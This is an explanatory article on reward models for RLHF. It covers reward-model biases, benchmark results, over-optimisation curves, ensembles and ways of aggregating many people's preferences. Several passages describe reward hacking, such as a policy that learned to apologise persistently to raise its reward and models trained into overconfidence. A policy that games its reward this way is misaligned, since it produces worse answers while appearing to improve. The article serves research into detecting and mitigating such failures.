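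All five reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the unhedged one higher. Training on such scores would tend to reward a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

The scores also varied slightly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model. Recipes like Olmo 3's, which take both answers in a pair from other models, give a reward model many chances to learn those models' styles.

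### Benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained model

Developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers of known quality. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users, and tested more than 100 reward models. In most categories, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. In the ties category, it has to give equally good answers similar scores and score them all above the wrong ones.

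| | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | LMUnit 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Scoring layer | Model as judge | Model as judge | Model as judge |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
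| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, were hard for every model. A high average score on the benchmark does not rule out biases. The Skywork model still had the highest average score when Fein and colleagues tested it in 2026, and it was one of the five models in which they found biases.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The average quality of a model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score, so the benchmark is a good guide to best-of-N performance.

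Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because their developers had built them on a different version of the language model from the one being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

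Best-of-N may be easier to predict because the model that writes the answers never changes, whereas PPO moves the policy towards answers that the benchmark does not contain. Razin and others, cited by Malik and colleagues, found that a reward model's usefulness in training depends on how much its scores vary between answers to the same prompt, as well as on how it ranks them. An accurate reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score provides little to learn from.

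*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained on those models.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model is built from a language model that already associates some words with good things and others with bad ones. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for traces of these associations in ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which identified the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling.

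The team ranked the tokens by score and compared the positions of words from a list that psychologists use. The list includes agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in 27 versions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

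The ten highest-scoring tokens from the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. Those from the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The researchers had earlier studied two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

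Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models themselves, both before and after their developers tuned them to follow instructions. They also used the relation behind DPO, in which the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward. To keep irrelevant tokens from dominating, they weighted this quantity by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

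½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives to a token and q the probability that Llama gives to it. To turn Gemma into Llama, training would have to make tokens with high values more likely. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest value for the small instruction-tuned models, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

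To separate the influence of the base model from that of the preferences, the team trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap shrank with more data and had largely disappeared at roughly 100,000 comparisons.

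That amount was not enough for every base model. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and the gap between Qwen and the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between publicly available Llama- and Gemma-based reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

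These results weaken the claim that a reward model represents its annotators. If the same choices produce two different sets of scores, the difference cannot come from the annotators. Their choices probably determine the scores on questions that the comparisons cover well, while the base model determines the rest. One-word answers about the greatest thing in the world probably fall in the second group, because few annotators would have compared them.

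The base model's values may also enter training twice, through the reference model and through the reward model, because the exact solution to the RLHF objective combines the reference model's probabilities with the reward. When the reward model and the policy come from the same language model, as Malik and colleagues recommend for PPO, both can favour the same values. However, Christian and colleagues measured the scores of short answers, so their results do not show how large the difference would be in a finished assistant's conversations.

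### How quality rises and then falls

Optimisation makes a reward model's errors more important, because the policy learns to produce the answers that the reward model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect by replacing human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores, known as the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

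They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the answers with the gold model. At first both scores rose. Eventually the gold score fell while the smaller model's score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues described the gold score, R, as a function of d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

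The starting policy has a score of zero. The constant a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both constants depend on the optimisation method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

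If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold score is d − 0.2d², which peaks when 1 − 0.4d = 0, at d = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25 nats (units based on natural logarithms). By the usual formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, this corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

| Samples (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
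| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Sixteen samples already achieve 79% of the maximum gain. Going from 1,400 samples to a million takes about 700 times as much computation and makes the chosen answers worse. Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula is only an upper bound, so d is best understood here as a way of expressing the number of samples.

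In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The policy also moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-N does for a similar improvement, so a safe distance for one method cannot be used to infer a safe distance for the other.

Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then be only 2 points better on average, because half the advantage is noise. A higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall in quality requires a different kind of error, or noise that breaks these assumptions.

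A reward model may learn to reward a feature that was correlated with quality in the comparisons it was trained on, but is not in the unusual answers that optimisation finds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, which raised its reward until training collapsed.

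The KL penalty did not solve the problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It raised the smaller reward model's score at a given distance from the initial policy, but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping training early would have. The team warns that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarisation. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and measured quality with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. In all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model.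 When the KL constraint was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods.

The team also treated each policy as a reward model, using the score that DPO implies, and measured how accurately it ranked pairs of answers. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no clear relationship with the quality of the answers the models generated. A developer who watches only the training statistics could therefore miss the decline.

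### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons allow more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the average improvement in true quality:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and σ measures how much true quality varies between answers. p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt, so it also indicates how well comparisons carry over between prompts. When K is small, it limits the improvement. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data limits the improvement instead, and further optimisation only risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

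The safe distance therefore grows roughly as log(pM), so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would add 6.2 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the theory over this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the best gold score for each amount of data, M. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so this test hardly distinguishes the two curves. Under both, even a many-fold increase in data brings only a modest improvement. The test measured only the size of the best improvement. The rule for the safe distance comes from the theory, which assumes independent, normally distributed quality.

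### What a gold reward can show about people

A gold reward makes these experiments affordable because nobody has to judge thousands of answers at each stage of training. Unlike people, it also gives the same answer the same score every time. Some experiments add random errors to the labels. Aouad and colleagues, for example, used a version of the dataset in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. But random errors do not reproduce lasting disagreements between annotators or the mistakes that many of them share.

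The gold model is a reward model with learned faults of its own. If it and the smaller model both overrate confident answers, the gold score can keep rising while a well-informed person would see the answers getting worse. These experiments can therefore understate the damage. However, some of the reward models in these studies are very small, and developers who retrain their reward models on new comparisons may be able to optimise further. The 1,400 samples in the worked example are not a limit for any actual assistant.

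Evidence from human comparisons supports the general pattern. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used the first model to train the policy and the second to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

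Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both of Bai and colleagues' reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data. The reward models would therefore tend to share errors, so the experiment probably understates the problem. Human approval is also an imperfect standard. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more wrong answers from models after RLHF, and a gold reward that perfectly predicted approval would have scored this as an improvement.

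There is strong evidence that excessive optimisation can reduce quality. The exact curves apply only to the models and the stand-ins for human judges used in each experiment. Testing the curves against human judgement would require repeated judgements from people at many levels of optimisation.

### Combining reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make those mistakes harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

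Suppose five reward models score two answers. Four give the first answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give the second answer 2 points. Averaging the scores favours the first answer, by 2.2 to 2. Taking the lowest score favours the second, by 2 to −1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours the second, by 2 to 0.92.

In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the gain was about 75%. The two cautious methods avoided over-optimisation in both cases, but plain averaging did not when the labels contained errors. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

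Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on human comparisons, with a larger reward model and a separate language model as judges. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles whose members differed only in later training. But neither kind removed errors that all its members shared. Summaries were still too short when models were trained for factual accuracy and too long when they were trained for overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

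Averaging reward models helps less when their errors are more correlated. If all the errors have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging k models multiplies the error variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With five models, this reduces the variance to 36% of a single model's when ρ is 0.2, but only to 84% when ρ is 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that adding more reward models with a shared bias brings the policy closer to the one that the biased reward favours.

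### Stopping earlier, collecting new data and using written judgements

Early stopping limits the damage from a faulty reward model but does not correct the model. It also requires a separate measure of quality, because the training reward keeps rising after the answers start to get worse. A second reward model, preferably one with different pretraining, can provide this measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends both limiting how far the policy moves and changing the reward itself, since neither is enough alone.

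Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers addresses the mismatch more directly, because annotators can mark down the faults that optimisation has produced. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although they did not collect the extra comparisons from the policy as it changed. Malik and colleagues' PPO results suggest that the relevance of the data matters too, since performance dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts.

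Gleave and Irving chose which comparisons to label by picking those on which an ensemble was uncertain, and found that this worked no better than choosing at random, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead proposes updating the reward model during training with information from the policy's internal activity, so that the policy has no fixed set of faults to exploit.

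Generative reward models judge or compare answers in words instead of using only a scoring layer. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the leading scoring model by 12 points in mathematics but trailed it by 18 points on staying on topic, which suggests that developers could choose different judges for different tasks. The benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, so it does not show whether generative judges are harder to exploit. GPT-4's preference for emojis and links suggests that written judgements can introduce their own biases.

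### Removing one bias at a time

Developers can also try to correct a known bias directly. Fein and colleagues took the reward models' internal activity for long and short versions of the same correct answers and calculated the average difference. This gave them a direction, p, that represents length. If h is the reward model's activity for a new answer, the correction removes the part of h that lies along p before the last layer calculates the score:

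h_new = h − (p · h)p

On chat prompts not used to find the direction, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. The accuracy of best-of-64 on school mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, while the average RewardBench 2 score fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction reduced the penalty for hedging, but the method did not correct for agreement with the user. It also failed on the preference for particular models' writing styles, which Fein and colleagues class as too complex for such a simple correction.

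Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty for length. With the penalty, the model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

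A developer who tests the corrected reward model only on a fixed set of answers could easily miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The difference appears only in the answers the policy produces after optimisation. The team reviewed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone without another replacing it.

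Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction by optimising against the new reward, starting from at least two different policies. Developers should then measure changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

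## Combining many people's preferences into one reward

A reward model without these biases would still have to give each answer a single score, even when people value the answer differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator was following.

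They imagine a company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college. It asks its customers, most of them well off, which answers they prefer. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give answers that mention it lower scores. This spares the majority a slight annoyance but deprives low-income students of advice that could determine whether they can afford college.

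Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted score as the utility of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's combined choices, even if no real user has those tastes.

### Reward fitting as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count. This is an 18th-century voting rule that, in this setting, ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to the other answers on average. The proof is short. Training stops when a small change to an answer's score no longer reduces the loss. At that point, for every answer y,

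average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z)

where both averages run over the answers z that y meets in comparisons. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO follows the same rule.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If these are the only two answers, A gets the higher score. Now add C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B, and suppose every pair is compared equally often.

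| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models produce many such near-duplicates, so a reward can depend on how often each idea appeared in the sample. It describes a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. A developer who uses it must first decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

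The supporters of A could win back the top place by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 60%. The Borda count is well known for rewarding this tactic. Paid annotators have little reason to use it, but users whose votes train a model may care about the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a fitting method by Kleine Buening and others, the Median-of-MLEs, that leaves people little to gain from such manipulation.

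Real reward models can also break a rule that the Borda count follows, which is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. Halpern and colleagues present a proof by Ge and others that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when developers train only a reward model's last layer. All comparisons then share the same few weights, so weights that fit most comparisons can reverse a unanimous one.

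Social choice theory is the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. According to *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, the field's impossibility results rule out a perfect method for doing this.

The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, which may suit a general assistant. It can also favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. Shirali and colleagues took a Pew survey question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, on a four-step scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each answer. The Borda count ranked the third answer on the scale highest, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average estimated score. A modest change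 in how often each answer appeared in comparisons also changed the Borda winner.

Disagreement does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Distortion arises when some answers, such as the one about the Pell Grant, matter far more to some people than to others.

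### Strength of feeling

A comparison does not record how much a person cares, but random variation in people's choices can reveal some of this information. Suppose 55% of people value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 45% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.33 for A and 0.725 for B. Let each person choose by a Bradley-Terry rule with sharpness s, so that the chance of picking A is σ(s · (value of A − value of B)). A's share of all choices is then

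0.55 · σ(0.1s) + 0.45 · σ(−s)

| Sharpness s | People who slightly prefer A choose it | People who strongly prefer B choose it | A's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 41% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 40% |
| 23 | 91% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% | 55% |

When people always choose the answer they value more, A wins with 55% of the choices, although B is worth more than twice as much on average. When choices are noisier, people with a slight preference often choose the answer they value less, while those with a strong preference seldom do, so B wins. In this example, A wins only if s is above about 23. Developers usually want consistent annotators, but consistency can make it harder to recover how strong people's preferences are.

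Halpern and colleagues report that when annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, many developers replace the votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. This discards the size of the majority, along with any evidence that noise in the votes gave about how strong the annotators' preferences were.

More data cannot fully solve the problem. Two populations can produce exactly the same win rates and still differ in which answer has the higher average value, so a method that uses only anonymous comparisons cannot always find the better answer.

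### From a majority to near unanimity

Optimisation can then enlarge the majority's advantage. If people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, the fitted scores differ by log(60/40), or 0.41. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a policy that starts out equally likely to produce A or B ends with odds of (60/40)^(1/β) in favour of A.

| Preference for A | Probability of A at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
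|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

At β = 0.1, the answer that 40% of people prefer has almost disappeared. Xiao and others call this preference collapse. It can occur even if the reward model has learned the 60–40 split perfectly, because the objective rewards high scores and does nothing to preserve the proportions. At β = 1, the policy reproduces the split only because the base model gave both answers equal probability. If the base model had given A a probability of 20%, training would have raised it to only 27%.

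In practice, training may stop before it reaches this optimum. A model's text can also become less varied in general, which is a related problem with additional causes.

### How much average value can be lost

Whether an aggregation rule works well depends on its aim. Gölz and colleagues use a modest one, a high average value across users. They define a method's distortion as

distortion = (best achievable average value) / (average value of the trained policy)

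and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 4 means that, for some population, a policy chosen with full knowledge of people's values would be four times as good on average.

Their model makes several assumptions. Everyone values answers on a common scale from 0 to 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule with the same sharpness, s. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and lets the policy give any probabilities to the possible answers. The results below also assume unlimited comparisons. If each person supplies only one, no method can guarantee a distortion below

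(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is close to s/2 once s is large. At s = 1 the limit is 1.08, at s = 5 it is 2.53, and at s = 10 it is 5.00.

The reason is that in some populations, comparisons give no information about which answer is best. Suppose s is 10. A minority of 31.6% values one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 68.4% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special answer's average value is 0.316, about 4.6 times the 0.068 of any other. Nearly everyone in the minority votes for it, and so do 27% of the majority, because their preference against it is weak. It therefore wins half of its comparisons with each other answer, and the other answers also split evenly against one another, so no amount of comparison data can identify the special answer.

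Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about s for large s and at most the square of the formula above, which is 25 when s is 10. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in s. In an example with s = 10 and three answers, 999 of every 1,000 people value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, and the remaining person values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B almost always lose to C, but B beats C 0.105% of the time and A only 0.062%, because one person's strong preference for B outweighs the others' slight preference for A. If C appears several thousand times as often as A or B in the comparisons, these results determine the scores, and B scores higher than A.

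C has the highest score, so the error does no harm if the policy can produce C. But if the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit prevents the policy from shifting to C, and RLHF puts nearly all its probability on B. The average value is then 0.001, whereas A would have given 0.1. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed s, if the choice of one answer in a pair can depend on the choice of the other.

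*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) attributes the exponential loss in such examples to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply measures the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities. If the probabilities never differ by more than a factor of 20, B is about 3. In what the reply calls a representative regime, RLHF's distortion is proportional to s · B, apart from logarithmic factors. When both answers in each pair are drawn independently from the reference model, distortion grows only in proportion to s, as does the best possible guarantee, though RLHF's constant may be larger.

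The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allowed the comparisons to come from any source and did not settle the matched case. The reply also analyses a modified method that clips the fitted scores to a limited range before optimising the policy. InstructGPT's annotators compared answers from the developers' own models, which is fairly close to the favourable case. Recipes that take their pairs from other developers' models, such as Olmo 3's, could be further from it, although they involve little direct disagreement between people.

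Both results describe the worst population anyone could construct, and ordinary disagreement may cost far less.

### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

Some collective preferences do not fit on a single scale. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, B to C by 60 to 40, and C to A by 70 to 30. These majorities form a cycle, even if each person's ranking is consistent. C has the highest Borda count, with an average of 55% support against the other two, so RLHF without a KL penalty would always produce C, even though most people prefer B to C.

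Nash learning from human feedback keeps the pairwise results and does not reduce them to a score. A developer first trains a model to predict, for any two answers, what share of people would prefer the first. The win rate of one policy against another is the average of these predictions over the answers the policies give. Training then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

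In practice, the policy plays against opponents generated from its own earlier versions. In the cyclic example, the solution gives A 25% of the time, B 50% and C 25%. No opponent can win against it more than 50% of the time. For example, against an opponent that always answers C, the solution wins 0.25 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 50% of the time.

The best policy for average value is one of those rivals, so it cannot beat the Nash policy either. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the best bound any method can guarantee, which is about s/2. The result holds for any reference model, any KL limit and any way of sampling comparisons, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

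Nash learning still optimizes for the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, taking one simulated comparison from each person. They measured distortion within six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 under Nash learning, compared with 1.12 when the coffee was chosen at random. Training had raised average satisfaction overall but lowered it for several groups. The theory gives no guarantee for comparisons with as little noise as these, so the figure of 1.28 also suggests that typical losses can be much smaller than the worst case.

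### Protecting groups

In max-min methods, a developer divides people into groups, fits a reward for each, and trains the policy to maximize the lowest group's average reward. In the example with a 55% majority, always giving B yields 0.5 for the majority and 1 for the minority. A max-min policy would give A 45% of the time, so that each group gets about 0.545. The majority gains 0.045 and the minority loses 0.455, which lowers the overall average from 0.725 to 0.545.

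The arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores also matters when a method compares groups. Adding 1 to all of the majority's values would not change any predicted choice, but it would make the max-min policy always give B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this ambiguity. A developer who wants a max-min policy must therefore add an assumption about how satisfaction in one group compares with satisfaction in another.

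A related method, group robust preference optimisation, minimises the training loss of the group whose loss is highest. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group with a lower loss can still be far from the best result available to it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for policies that cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

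The method Brodkey and colleagues propose gives different answers to different users. It keeps a separate policy for each group, blends the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates those policies using a single comparison from that user. In the coffee study, the worst group's distortion fell to 1.08. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas, and the worst group's distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning. The developer has to define the groups in advance and know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and afterwards. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

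### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

When nobody has recorded the groups, a reward model can still report how far opinions differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation τ for each answer, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(τ_A² + τ_B²) )

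where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large τ marks an answer that some annotators liked and others did not.

The team tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, after removing the record of which instruction applied. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 77% for one trained on the harmlessness data and 53% for one trained on both, so the method detected that information was missing.

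The team then used prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A second distributional version, which assigns probabilities to a set of possible scores, did so for 32.1% when the team used its average score. The rate fell to 13.4% when they used a pessimistic score, taken from the lowest 1% of its distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The team tested only the reward models and did not train an assistant with them. Penalising disagreement suits safety, but it would favour bland answers to questions of taste.

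Another approach fits a small set of weighted reward models that reproduces the split among annotators. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A, models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. Halpern and others developed a way to fit such a set without knowing who the annotators are. A developer could train a policy on each reward model and pick one at random for each request, in proportion to the models' weights, so that the minority's preferred answer would sometimes be given. But with a 60–40 split, 52% of users would get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if everyone got the majority's choice. Showing several answers together avoids that loss but gives the user more to read.

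### A reward for each person

Personalised rewards let a model give each user the answer they prefer. Few users will supply enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so most methods first learn a small set of components, such as a preference for brevity or a formal tone, from everyone's data. They then use a few choices from a new user to set the weight of each component for that user.

Several comparisons from the same person are much more informative than the same number from different people. If each person makes one comparison and the results split evenly, the population may be indifferent, or it may consist of two equal camps with strong opposite views. A second comparison from each person can distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences under certain structural conditions. Shirali and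 colleagues show how pairs of labels from the same annotator can partly correct DPO towards the average reward. A dataset without annotator identifiers lacks the information needed to link comparisons from the same person.

Full accuracy takes more resources. Shirali and colleagues found a DPO-like loss that leads to the right policy when every type of user labels every example, but it uses only the examples on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the rest. To use all the data, a developer must train and store separate reward models.

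Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. A user who dislikes an accurate answer about vaccines would train a personal reward model to give it a low score. Shirali and colleagues therefore see a case for using one policy for everyone when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### Whether preferences are the right target

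All these methods take people's preferences as given and differ in how they combine them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and others reject that starting point. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values cannot be traded against one another on a single scale. A person may prefer a flattering reference letter and still believe a good referee should be honest. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards.

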